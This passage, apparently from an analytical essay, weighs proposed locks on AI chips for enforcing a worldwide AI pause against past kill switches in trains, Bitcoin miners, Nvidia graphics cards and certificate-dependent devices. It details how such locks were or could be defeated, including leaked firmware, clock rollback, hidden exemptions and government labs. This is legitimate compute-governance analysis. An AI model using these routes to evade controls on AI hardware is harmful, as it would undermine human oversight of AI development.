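The location check used seven rectangles on the map. The first was a strip about 40 metres wide and 550 metres long next to Bydgoszcz's main station, on the site of PESA, a rival train manufacturer. Another covered Newag's own workshop, where the lock worked only if someone had switched on an extra setting, presumably for testing.

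The standstill check did not need location data, because a train taken apart in a workshop stands still for three weeks, which a train in regular service hardly ever does.

The researchers examined 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented functions in 24 of them, or 83%. That share probably doesn't hold for all Impuls trains, because the researchers mostly examined trains that had already broken down.

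Some trains could also be unlocked by pressing a sequence of buttons in the cab. According to BadCyber, a software update removed this option after the media reported that SPS had got an Impuls running. If so, whoever wrote the update knew about the lock.

These trains are a borderline case of remote locking because nobody had to send them a command. Whoever wrote the code had decided years earlier when the trains would stop. One train had a device with a mobile modem, and the main computer sent that device the lock's status. Somebody may therefore have been able to see remotely that the train was locked, but the researchers did not report any way to lock it remotely.

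### The train that stopped a year late

On 21 November 2022 an Impuls that was not in any workshop refused to run. Its computer reported a failed compressor, but the mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. The software contained a rule that reported this failure if three things were true:

- the day was 21 or later
- the month was 11 or later
- the year was 2021 or later

The programmer presumably wanted the train to fail from 21 November 2021 onwards, since it was due for servicing that month. But the rule compares the day, month and year separately, so it lets the train run on 5 January 2022, because 5 is less than 21 and 1 is less than 11. It stops the train on only 21 days each year, the last ten of November and the last eleven of December.

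In 2021 the train went in for servicing early, and it came back in January 2022, when the rule was false. A correct comparison would have stopped it then, right after it left the workshop. Because of the mistake, it ran for another ten months and then broke down when no competitor had worked on it recently. This report counts that as an accidental failure, though the lock that failed should not have been there. ROLLINGSTOCK Agency wrote that several trains failed to start after that date, but the detailed accounts describe only one.

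*Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) reports that train 31WE-015 locks itself again on 21 December each year and recovers on 1 January. The researchers had only changed stored settings on the other trains. Fixing this one would have meant changing its program, and it would then have needed a new certificate before it could legally run, so they left it as it was.

AI chips that check dates could have the same fault. Suppose a permission runs until 3 March 2030 and a chip compares the day, month and year separately. On 28 February the chip would stop, with three days left, because 28 is greater than 3. Testing with weekly permissions would expose this mistake within about a month. A mistake that matters only on leap days could stay hidden for years and then stop every chip of that design at once.

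### Newag's denial

After the first reports, Newag said "Our software is clean," according to Railway Supply. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code in its possession contained no locking function. The company suggested that competitors had tampered with the trains and said it had notified law enforcement.

Most of what the public knows about the code comes from researchers paid by SPS, a competitor of Newag. But Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, found their conclusions credible. The tampering theory also fits the facts poorly. The first trains stopped before SPS hired the researchers. A competitor would have had to alter trains belonging to operators all over the country, and it is hard to see why it would add a lock that disabled trains in independent workshops but normally not in Newag's.

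Newag states in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. This clears Dragon Sector, but somebody else could have changed the software earlier.

Newag has also accused the researchers of knowingly infringing its copyright. In its "White Book", Newag (2025) argues that they must have known, because the trains' screens displayed warnings. Woźniak noticed that the warnings seem to have appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, which is when the lock should have stopped it. The screens and the locks run on separate systems, so it would be odd for both to use 21 days by chance. When he asked what triggered the warnings, the company said it didn't know because it had not written them.

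The company has a stronger argument about safety. It says that unauthorised changes to control systems endanger passengers, and that the researchers' talks teach people how to hack trains, including other manufacturers' trains that use the same controllers. A railway should worry about outsiders changing a train's settings without full documentation. The locks may have been unsafe too, since 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* reported that locked trains also had an altered emergency-stop signal.

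In December 2024 the researchers returned to the German congress with an update. According to the summary of their talk, 38C3's *We've not been trained for this* (2024), train operators told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock one train, which took the company ten minutes. Newag told Woźniak that its technicians had restored the integrity of the systems through "diagnostics, verification, and validation". It is hard to believe that a company could open a lock so quickly without knowing it existed, but the account of the unlocking comes from people Newag is suing.

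The locks probably came from someone with access to Newag's software. The evidence doesn't show who ordered them or whether the company's management knew.

### The lawsuits and investigations

In response to the disclosure, Newag demanded that railways withdraw the unlocked trains from service, as 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported. It also asked Poland's Internal Security Agency for special surveillance of everyone who had attended the researchers' first talk, at a Polish conference.

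In 2024 Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). The copyright case opened on 28 August. Newag asked for almost 6 million złoty, about €1.4 million, and the judge refused its request to close the trial to the public. Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, told Woźniak that the case looked as if it might be a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to discourage public criticism.

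Much of the copyright dispute is about what counts as a repair. To understand the locks, the researchers had to copy the software and decompile it, which means turning machine code back into something people can read. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful buyer of a program may do this to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that the researchers had no right to decompile anything because they changed only a stored value and so corrected no error. Woźniak compares this to claiming that nobody needed to understand an engine because the repair took one small screw. Changing only the stored value kept the trains' certificates valid, so if the court accepts Newag's argument, it will penalise the researchers for being cautious.

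By December 2024, the researchers had also counted six official investigations, two of them criminal. ROLLINGSTOCK Agency reported that both law enforcement and Poland's competition authority had taken up the case. Newag had also made complaints, so some of the investigations may not be aimed at Newag.

None of these proceedings seems to have produced a public result by late 2026. In the group's accounts for 2025, Newag (2026) reported three court cases decided that year, two about an agent's commission and one about a supplier's pay. In the note on pending cases, it described only a dispute over land. The accounts date from April 2026, more than four years after the first train arrived at SPS.

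### When the buyer does not know about the lock

A railway that knows its trains have a lock can demand the key in the contract or buy from another manufacturer. Farmers in the tractor repair dispute at least know that dealers hold software they need. SPS's mechanics had no reason to suspect a lock, so they spent months looking for a broken part.

The locks were discovered because they disabled many trains in several cities, and because one activated on the wrong date. A lock meant to be used only once, in a war for example, would produce no such clues. The number of known cases, which also include a shutdown feature in mining machines, is therefore a minimum.

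Newag has not obviously lost much business over the scandal. Its sales of electric and hybrid multiple-unit trains doubled from 396 million złoty in 2024 to 800 million in 2025. Many of those trains may have been ordered before the scandal, so a newer order is more informative. Four of the trains the researchers dealt with were in Kraków, and in January 2026 the surrounding region and its railway ordered seven more trains from Newag for 311 million złoty. The price includes maintenance, which leaves less work for independent workshops. The buyers may have believed Newag or had few other manufacturers to choose from.

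Owners of the chips Buterin proposes would know about the lock, and anyone could check the week's signatures. Owners would therefore have a test that the railways lacked. If their chips stopped while all three signatures were valid, they would know at once that something other than a missing signature had stopped them.

Hidden code that kept chips running would be harder to notice. A manufacturer, perhaps under pressure from its government, could make chips in certain places ignore a missing signature, much as the trains' location check normally spared trains in Newag's own workshop. The owners would have no reason to complain, and the exception might stay secret until a pause began. An inspector could look for it by withholding new signatures from a few chips for a week to see whether they stopped. But the chips would have to stay in their data centre during the test, because a chip that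 checks its location might stop as it should anywhere else.

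## Mining machines, graphics cards and other computing hardware

Newag's customers had no easy way to read the code that stopped their trains. The Chinese company Bitmain published the software for its Bitcoin-mining machines, but it still took about nine months for someone to point out publicly that the code could stop the machines remotely. These machines are the closest comparison to the AI chips in Buterin's proposal because they contain specialised chips, run day and night in large warehouses and earn nothing while they are off.

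### A question every few minutes

Bitcoin miners compete to solve numerical puzzles, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the network's total computing power. Switching off half of that power would double the share of every miner still running, so miners have an unusually direct reason to sabotage one another.

On 26 April 2017 someone launched a website about code in Bitmain's Antminer machines that could shut them down remotely, and named the code Antbleed. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else’s)*, an Antminer contacted an internet address belonging to Bitmain when it came online, and again every one to eleven minutes. It was programmed to send its serial number and network addresses, which could be enough to identify the buyer. The machine went on mining if the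 server returned "true", but printed "Stop mining!!!" and stopped if it returned "false".

The regular check-ins worked as a remote stop command rather than a renewable permission, because a machine that got no reply kept mining. When Bitmain shut down its test server in December 2016, the machines continued to run. If they had needed a "true" reply to continue, all of them would have stopped within eleven minutes.

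Bitmain's replies were not signed, so an Antminer would obey any computer that it reached at Bitmain's address. An internet provider, or a hacker who redirected the address, could have answered in Bitmain's place. The Antbleed website warned that an attacker could shut down Antminers all over the world this way, according to Brave New Coin's *Antbleed exposes 70 percent of bitcoin miners to attack*. If Bitmain had signed each reply together with a random number from the machine, so that old replies could not be reused, an outsider would have needed Bitmain's secret key to forge a reply.

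Nobody published a count of the machines with the code, which dated from July 2016, but Bitmain listed five affected models. Bitcoin Magazine's anonymous source thought the affected machines supplied at least half of the network's computing power, judging by Bitmain's lead in the market, while Brave New Coin put the figure at 70%. When one Canadian mine owner tested his whole farm, 12% of his machines stopped, according to crypto.news' *Feature, Bug or Backdoor?*. These were most, but not all, of his machines made since Bitmain added the code.

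The 12% probably understates how much computing power he could have lost, because newer machines are faster. If the affected machines were three times as fast as the others, they supplied

0.12 × 3 / (0.12 × 3 + 0.88) = 0.29

or 29% of the farm's computing power. The same difference between counting machines and counting compute would arise in a pause on AI.

### Bitmain's explanation

Bitmain first replied that the code "does not provide any kind of remote control to Bitmain" over other people's machines. Its fuller statement, *Antminer Firmware Update* (2017), described an unfinished anti-theft feature. Many owners keep their machines in someone else's warehouse, and some operators had refused to return them. Bitmain mentioned about 1,000 machines withheld in Shenyang, China, in 2014 and about 2,000 in Georgia in 2015. In 2017, someone in Canada had withheld and sold some of Bitmain's own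 machines. The company said that leaving the unfinished code in place was a bug, and admitted that outsiders could exploit it.

The explanation is plausible, but the feature would have been a poor defence against these thefts. A warehouse operator controls the network and could have blocked Bitmain's address, and the machines would then have run normally. Bitmain recommended blocking the address to owners who did not want to install new firmware.

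Bitcoin's users were then fighting over how the network should handle more transactions, and Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, said he wouldn't be surprised if Bitmain had added the code as a last resort for shutting down competitors. Anyone could read the code, which made it an odd place to hide such a feature, but Todd thought Bitmain had probably underestimated how many people would read it.

Within about a day of the code becoming public, Bitmain released firmware without it, according to CoinDesk's *Antbleed*, but each owner then had to install the new version.

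Bitmain is not known to have used the code against a customer. Developers and mine owners stopped machines in tests, and Wang Chun, who ran a group of miners that shared their winnings, said Bitmain had never used it. When the story broke, Bitmain's address did not lead to a server, so the company would have had to set one up again before using the code. A mass shutdown would have shown up in public statistics on the network's computing power, but a single stopped machine would have looked like an ordinary breakdown.

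Bitmain said it would keep developing the feature, but the lock would be off by default and customers would run their own servers, much as companies do for Windows activation. That would let an owner disable a stolen machine without giving Bitmain the same power.

Bitmain has removed the code but remains under suspicion. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate Intelligence Committee warned in *Senate Report 119-51* that staff in China could control Bitmain's machines in American mines, some of which are near military sites. The evidence it cites is a 2023 newspaper article about the discovery of the code in 2017. The Department of Homeland Security had also investigated whether anyone could use the machines to spy or to damage the power grid, according to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025). Bitmain denied that it could control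 machines remotely and called the allegations "unequivocally false".

Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking the Commerce Department about the risk in March 2026, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick re Bitmain* (2026). The letter puts Bitmain's share of the market for Bitcoin-mining computers at 90%. No public evidence has emerged of a newer lock in the machines, but American officials still treat them as if they might have one, nine years after Bitmain removed a lock that it apparently never used. Governments that buy AI chips from a rival country would probably have the same doubts. Dividing the signatures among three bodies would reassure them only if they also believed that the manufacturer had kept no other way to disable the chips.

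### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also makes graphics cards for gamers. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many of these cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia therefore built a limiter into the RTX 3060, a $329 card released on 25 February. The limiter detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed.

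This was a performance limit, not a remote lock, because nobody could turn it on or off from a distance. It is still useful evidence, since Nvidia was trying to stop owners from doing something profitable with computing hardware in their possession.

Nvidia had told journalists that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". A graphics driver is the program a computer uses to operate its graphics card. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limiter relied on a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Altering only one of them should therefore not have disabled the limiter.

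The first version of the limiter lasted 18 days. On 15 March, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) reported that Nvidia had accidentally defeated it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explained that the company had released driver version 470.05 to developers and testers of early Windows versions without the complete limiter code. With this driver, the card made 45 to 50 million attempts a second at Ethereum's puzzle instead of 25 million, according to Notebookcheck.

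Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. Notebookcheck found that people could still download it. A company that withdraws a file can't delete the copies people have saved.

Cards that shipped from mid-May 2021 had a second version of the limiter and required a newer driver, so the leaked driver did not work on them. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) predicted that these changes would work unless Nvidia made another mistake. Owners of earlier cards could keep using the leaked driver.

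Mining software partly defeated the second version after about three months. In August 2021 one program raised the affected cards from about half to about 70% of their full speed. In May 2022, about a year after the second version appeared, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which made the limiter pointless. Nobody seems to have counted how many cards mined at full speed in the meantime.

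| Version | Start | Defeat | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 February 2021 | Nvidia's own driver, by 15 March 2021 | 18 days |
| Second | Mid-May 2021 | Mining software, partly in August 2021 and almost completely in May 2022 | About 3 months, then about 12 |

Neither version of Nvidia's limiter lasted as long as a pause of one or two years would. A lock designed into an AI chip from the start should be stronger, because Nvidia added the limiter to a cheap consumer card in a hurry and had only modest reasons to defend it.

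The first defeat is more worrying, because it took no skill. The card presumably accepted the driver because it was genuine Nvidia software. Engineers need to run chips without restrictions while they develop and test them, so a manufacturer of Buterin's chips might well keep unlocked firmware on its own computers. If the chips accepted any firmware the manufacturer had signed, one leaked file could unlock all of them. A government could get the same result by ordering the manufacturer to sign such a file.

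Anyone with the manufacturer's key could then run the chips without signatures from the three bodies. Designers could prevent this by requiring the three bodies to sign new firmware as well. They could also build the lock into the chip's circuits to stop updates from removing it, but then they could not use updates to fix flaws in the lock.

### Licences for shared processors

Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches in its chips, but it already sells data-centre software that uses renewable licences. The software divides one graphics processor among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the same server. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

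The effect of not having a licence depends on the product. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* covers the versions for office programs and professional graphics, and a newer Nvidia guide covers the version for computing, including AI. The penalties for graphics also affect CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its processors.

| Situation | Full speed for | What happens next |
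|---|---|---|
| Graphics version never gets a licence | 20 minutes | At most 15 frames a second, and slower CUDA programs; after 24 hours, 3 frames a second and no CUDA |
| Computing version never gets a licence | 20 minutes | Performance falls to an idle level |
| Computing version loses contact with the licence server | 7 days by default | Performance falls until the virtual machine renews its licence |

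Customers who run their own licence server can change the seven-day period. A virtual machine returns to full speed as soon as it gets a valid licence.

This is the closest product on sale to Buterin's lock. It fails closed, it can run on chips such as the H100, which many companies have used for AI, and by default it gives users a week to restore contact. It also slows the processor instead of switching it off. For a pause on AI, slowing chips to an idle level would work as well as switching them off, since an idle chip can't train anything. A gradual slowdown would also help when a signature goes missing by accident. If a chip ran at half speed for a day before it stopped, its owner would notice the problem and have time to look for the signature.

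Nvidia's software does not enforce every licence. For example, if a customer gives a whole graphics processor to one virtual machine for ordinary office programs, only the contract requires a licence. The status program then reports the product as licensed even though it has not borrowed a licence. When several people share a virtual machine in the office version, the software checks a licence for only one of them. Nvidia seems willing to rely on contracts for part of its revenue, probably because its customers are mostly companies that it could sue.

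Nvidia's licensing lock would rarely affect companies that train the largest AI models, because they normally use whole processors. A pause would have to cover those processors.

Hobbyists have circumvented licensing by writing imitation licence servers, as others did for Windows, but there seems to be no public estimate of how many processors rely on them. The share may well be small, because a large company would take a considerable legal risk to save on licence fees. A small share would be weak evidence of how common circumvention would be during a pause, when nobody could buy a licence.

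Accidental failures are better documented, though only by kind. If a virtual machine crashes or someone cuts its power, it does not return its licence, which can stay taken for seven days, according to Nvidia (2025). Suppose a company has 100 licences and its automated tests crash 15 virtual machines a day. After a week the dead machines would hold

15 × 7 = 105

licences, more than the company owns, and new machines would start without one. They would slow down after 20 minutes although the company had paid for everything it used. Nvidia's remedy is to shorten the loan, which presumably also leaves less time to repair a broken licence server.

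In November 2026, Nvidia's documentation listed several other known issues that could leave a paying customer without a licence. For example, licensing could fail after a Linux driver upgrade, or when network traffic went through a proxy, an intermediate server common in large companies. The list doesn't show how often these failures happen.

Buterin's chips would avoid the problem of lost licences, because one chip cannot use up his signatures. Faulty drivers and badly configured networks could still affect the chips.

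### Certificates that ran out

Some computing hardware has stopped working because a certificate expired, though it had not been sold with a lock and nobody intended to disable it. The same kind of mistake took Starlink offline in 2023.

A certificate is a signed document that lets one machine trust another by linking a public key to its owner, such as a company or a device. The organisation or company department that signs it, called a certificate authority, sets an expiry date to limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Software companies use certificates to sign their programs and are supposed to replace each one before it expires. Customers usually don't notice the replacement.

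On 7 March 2018, Oculus, Facebook's virtual-reality headset maker, let the certificate expire for one file in the PC program that its Rift headset needs. All Rift headsets stopped working, according to Sophos News' *Rift keels over after Oculus forgets to renew security certificate* (2018), though Oculus gave no number. Windows continues to accept a file after its certificate expires if the developer has added a trusted timestamp showing that the file was signed while the certificate was valid. The Rift's file apparently had no timestamp.

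The headsets were unusable for "the better part of a day", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018). HotHardware's *Oculus Rift Headsets Are Working Again Following Unexpected Downtime* (2018) reports that the head of the Rift team announced that the headsets were working again at about midnight and called the failure "a mistake on our end".

Delivering a new certificate was harder than making one. Oculus normally sent updates through the same software that had stopped working, and it admitted that the expired certificate was blocking them. It had to put a patch on its website and ask owners to download and run it themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift* (2018). Oculus gave $15 in store credit to everyone who had used a Rift since 1 February.

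A device that blocks unsigned code will also block a software fix unless the fix has a signature the device accepts. If the expired certificate is the one the device uses to check updates, it will reject the update that contains the new certificate. Rift owners could get around this because a PC lets its owner run programs from any source. If a device accepts software only through its own updater, and the updater has stopped working, someone may have to open the device or send it back to the manufacturer.

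### Eleven days without a Chromecast

Google had a similar failure seven years later with the Chromecast Audio and the second-generation Chromecast, a small device that plays video from a phone on a television. Each device has a certificate that proves to other equipment that Google made it. A Google certificate authority had signed these certificates, and the authority's own ten-year certificate expired on 9 March 2025, according to Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025).

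The Chromecasts were in working order, but apps trying to cast to them could no longer verify them and rejected them as "untrusted", according to TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning* (2025). PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week’s outage?* (2025) reported that the outage affected every device of both models. Google did not publish the number of devices. A user in its forum mentioned 100 million certificates but gave no source.

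On 13 March, Google began sending out new firmware that moved the devices to a new certificate authority. It expected the firmware to reach everyone the next day and declared the fault repaired on 17 March (Google, 2025). The engineer Tom Hebb had estimated that a repair could take more than a month.

The repair did not reach people who had reset their Chromecast to its factory settings, which Google's standard advice recommended for stubborn problems. Bitdefender mentions one such owner. A Chromecast must be online to receive new firmware, but after a reset it can't get online until its owner sets it up again with a phone app, and the app rejected the affected devices as untrusted. Google had to update the app as well, and the new version reached everyone only on 20 March, eleven days after the certificate expired.

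| | Oculus Rift, 2018 | Chromecast, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What expired | The certificate for one file in the PC software | The ten-year certificate of the authority that vouched for the devices |
| What refused to work | The Rift's software on the PC | Apps that connect to the device |
| Duration | Most of a day | About 5 to 8 days; up to 11 after a factory reset |
| Number affected | All headsets; no count | All devices of two models; no count |
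| Repair | A patch that owners downloaded themselves | Automatic firmware update, plus a new app for devices that owners had reset |

Within two days, some Chromecast owners reported in Google's forum that they had completed the setup by setting a false date on their phones. The same trick would work on AI chips whose permissions expire on a set date if owners could set back the chips' clocks.

Buterin's weekly signatures would be safer than a ten-year certificate in one respect, because an organisation that signs something every week has staff who know how to do it and finds out quickly when they forget. Whoever chose the expiry date of the Chromecast's certificate may have left Google long before it expired in 2025. A Reddit user quoted by Sophos News said such dates get missed because a developer makes a note of the certificate somewhere and moves to another job, and everyone else assumes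 that somebody will deal with it.

The three bodies would still have some rare tasks, such as replacing their keys every ten years. Chips that missed the update would stop, as they would after a change of signature algorithm. If the bodies started distributing the new keys several years early, and chips accepted both old and new keys in the meantime, only forgotten chips would be at risk.

Designers would also have to decide whether a chip could accept new firmware while it had no permission to run. If it couldn't, a fault in the lock could leave a data centre full of chips that nobody could repair remotely. But if paused chips accepted firmware that could change the lock, their owner would have a year or more to look for a way to exploit this.

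## How AI chips differ from the equipment in these cases

A lock on AI chips should be easier to enforce than one on phones, games or Chromecasts. Designers could build it into the chips' circuits, and most of the computing power for AI is in enormous buildings with relatively few owners, rather than in the homes and pockets of millions of people. But some of those owners are governments, or companies that a government would protect. Governments have had little reason to use their laboratories to break the lock on a game such as *Assassin's Creed II*, but they might use them to break a lock on AI chips.

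### Chips that are hard to hide

A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each using about a kilowatt, needs about 100 megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling. During a pause, an inspector could check the site's power use, with little need to examine the chips, and ask the owner for an explanation if it were still drawing 100 megawatts.

Inspectors could also test the lock before a pause. Suppose 5% of the chips in a data centre would keep running without a signature, which is about as many as a pause could tolerate. If inspectors withheld signatures from 59 chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one such chip would be 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. But the test finds only bypasses that are already installed, so an owner who waited until the pause began to install one would pass.

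Inspectors also have to know where the chips are, and nobody has a complete list. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* describes a $28.4 million shipment supposedly bound for Singapore. American officials could not find the recipient. At $30,000 per chip, the shipment would have contained almost a thousand chips.

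Owners also depend on the manufacturer for repairs and new software. Nvidia told reporters that smuggled products get no support, services or updates. People keep buying them, so the lack of support evidently doesn't make them worthless. It would matter even less in a pause of one or two years, because a chip can keep running old software without Nvidia's help. Updates are more useful before a pause, when the manufacturer can use them to fix flaws in any part of the lock that is in firmware.

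### Thousands of locks in one chip

A lock in the circuits themselves would be much harder to remove than the ones on games and PCs. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in every AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works independently of the others:

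1. When the chip is switched on, the block has a usage allowance of zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner passes to the controller.
3. The controller signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is fixed in its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
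5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

AI chips that need signatures to run use a renewable permission. Petrie rejected a stop command because nobody can reliably send one to a chip that its owner has shielded and disconnected from the internet. Random numbers stop anyone from reusing an old signature, so the chip does not need a trustworthy clock. It also stores no secrets that would be useful to an attacker.

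To use one of these chips, attackers would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working parts next to them, whereas they usually need to find only one way in. A laboratory can edit a chip's circuits with a beam of ions, although the newest chips have details too fine for most such tools. If a laboratory managed one edit a minute and each chip needed 5,000 edits, one machine would take about 83 hours per chip, or 95 years for 10,000 chips.

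The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

These estimates come from circuits that other engineers had already published, including a random number generator of 70 transistors and a signature checker of fewer than 9,000 logic gates. But Petrie analyses attacks only on paper and reports no prototype, simulation or attempted break-in, so the lock as a whole has no track record, even though its parts do. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining also sounded secure before its release, but it lasted 18 days.

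### A licence for one chip or a signature for all

A licence issued for one chip's random number works only on that chip, while Buterin's weekly signatures would work on every chip in the world.

| | Petrie's licences | Buterin's signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed | About 2 billion a day for a million chips | 3 a week |
| What the chip has to send out | About 10 kilobytes of random numbers | Nothing |
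| After a power cut | Every chip needs new licences | The current signatures still work |
| Protection against replay | A new random number each time | A clock or memory that the owner can't reset |
| Whom the controller can stop | Any chip, customer or country | Everyone or nobody |

The figure of 2 billion a day assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, as Petrie does in one of his calculations. That is about 23,000 signatures a second, so the controller would need a large computer system that held the secret key and answered requests day and night. Buterin's three bodies, by contrast, could keep their keys in vaults and take them out once a week.

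Data centres that stay offline for security would also have to send out the random numbers, and their owners might worry that other data was leaving too. A power cut would be especially inconvenient because every chip would restart with an allowance of zero, and the data centre would have to wait for the controller before using any of them.

In return, the controller could disable stolen chips or keep a hospital's chips running through a pause, which Buterin's signatures can't do. It could also cut off any customer, as Microsoft did to Nayara Energy. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that a thief with one key could unlock only some chips. Buterin couldn't accept that, because the three bodies could then sign for some batches and not others.

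It may be possible to combine the two designs. Petrie describes another kind of block that counts licences with antifuses, which are tiny links that a circuit can change only once. If every block counted the same weeks, one signed serial number would work for all of them, and five years of weekly renewals would need about 260 antifuses. An owner might try to freeze the count by cutting off the high voltage that antifuses need, so the block should not run until it has confirmed that the count went up. Chips that had been switched off would still have unused weeks, so they could keep running for that long during a pause.

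### Governments with laboratories

Petrie designed his lock mainly against private groups, such as a secret billion-dollar project to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The most important case for a worldwide pause is a government that openly attacks chips in its possession, which Petrie treats as a more ambitious case.

The people who took the harvesters from Melitopol had a few consultants and, at the time of CNN's report, had had at most two months. A government could study its chips for years before a pause. It may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, or it may have helped design or make the chips. To counter tampering at the factory, Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits.

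Having thousands of blocks protects a chip against physical tampering, but does little against a mistake in the design. If a faulty signature check accepts a forged licence, all 10,000 copies of that check will accept it, and so will every other chip of the same model. The owner could then unlock a whole data centre with a file, as pirates unlock games.

Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use different signature algorithms, and others would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits that the controller also has. He estimates that once a block without cryptography had been in use for five years, an attacker could guess a licence for it in about a year, so these blocks alone would barely outlast a one-year pause.

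Mixing lock designs within each chip works much better than giving each manufacturer its own design. If every chip contained four unrelated designs in equal numbers, breaking one would unlock no chips instead of a quarter of them, because three-quarters of the blocks on each chip would still be locked.

### AI that finds flaws

AI has become good at finding weaknesses in security systems. AI companies made the discoveries that led to the NSA's warning in December 2026, presumably using AI.

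AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws in ordinary software faster, and defenders can repair the flaws they find. When a lock is built into a chip's circuitry, defenders can use AI to find and fix mistakes only until the design goes to the factory. A block with about 9,000 gates is small enough to check far more thoroughly than Windows, but the circuit can't be changed after it is made, while attackers' AI keeps improving. A chip made in 2027 that had to enforce a pause in 2032 would face tools with five more years of development than any its designers could have used to test it.

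Flaws in chips can stay hidden for a long time. Meltdown, a flaw in Intel's processors, had existed for about two decades when researchers announced it in 2018. AI would probably shorten such delays, which would benefit whoever looks first. A government that found a flaw in the lock would have a strong reason to keep it secret until the pause began.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

NVIDIA, the company whose chips would matter most, opposes any lock. Its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which The Decoder attributes to chief security officer David Reber Jr., calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA argues that they create a single point of failure in processors that also run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, and that they would destroy trust in American technology.

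Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, the NSA's 1993 attempt to offer strong encryption while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it. But Clipper depended on stored keys that could open private messages. The keys in Buterin's scheme can only give permission to run, so a thief could use them to keep chips running during a pause but not to read anyone's data. It would be worse if an attacker destroyed every copy of a key because, as Petrie points out, the chips would then stop permanently. He recommends keeping backups in several places.

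The exemption for consumer hardware partly resolves the objection about hospitals, since a scanner doesn't need large numbers of AI chips. A hospital that rents computing power from a large data centre would still lose access to it during a pause.

Nvidia also rejects the comparison with anti-theft features on phones, and fairly points out that phone owners choose and control those themselves. Its own comparison is with a car whose dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake. American car lenders have used much the same device for years, though Nvidia evidently meant the example to sound absurd.

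The argument about a single point of failure holds for stopping the chips, but not for getting around the lock. Disrupting any one of Buterin's three bodies would be enough to stop the chips, so each body is a single point of failure. Getting around Petrie's lock would mean defeating thousands of blocks.

Much of Nvidia's post is about switches that work without the owner's knowledge, whereas Buterin's lock would be public. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the matter. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking AI chips, says that "Nvidia will say anything to keep selling chips".

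### One missed week in a thousand

If each of the three bodies misses one weekly renewal in 1,000, as in the earlier example, each would miss about one every 19 years, which would be an impressive record for an international organisation. The chance that at least one body misses a renewal in a given year is still 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%, and over ten years it is 79%.

The table shows what a grace period would change. The second column gives the results if every miss is independent, and the third gives them if one missed week in five is followed by another missed week.

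| Grace period | Chance of a worldwide stop in a year, independent misses | The same, if trouble tends to last | Longest delay before a pause takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 14% | 1 week |
| 1 week | 0.05% | 3% | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks | About 1 in 700,000 | 0.6% | 3 weeks |
| 4 weeks | Practically zero | 0.02% | 5 weeks |

A grace period also shortens the stops it does not prevent. If one body had an eight-day outage like Intoxalock's, starting just as a signature was due, a one-week grace period would cut the worldwide stop from eight days to one.

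The drawback is that the pause would take effect later. A two-week delay would use up only about 4% of a one-year pause, but Buterin wants the lock for a critical moment, when two weeks could matter a great deal. Owners would also know the chips were about to stop and would probably run them at full capacity until then.

The three bodies could publish a signed order cancelling the grace period. Honest owners would pass it on to their chips, but anyone determined to keep running them would not, which is the usual weakness of a stop command. A week of grace still seems worthwhile.

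### What Congress is about to require

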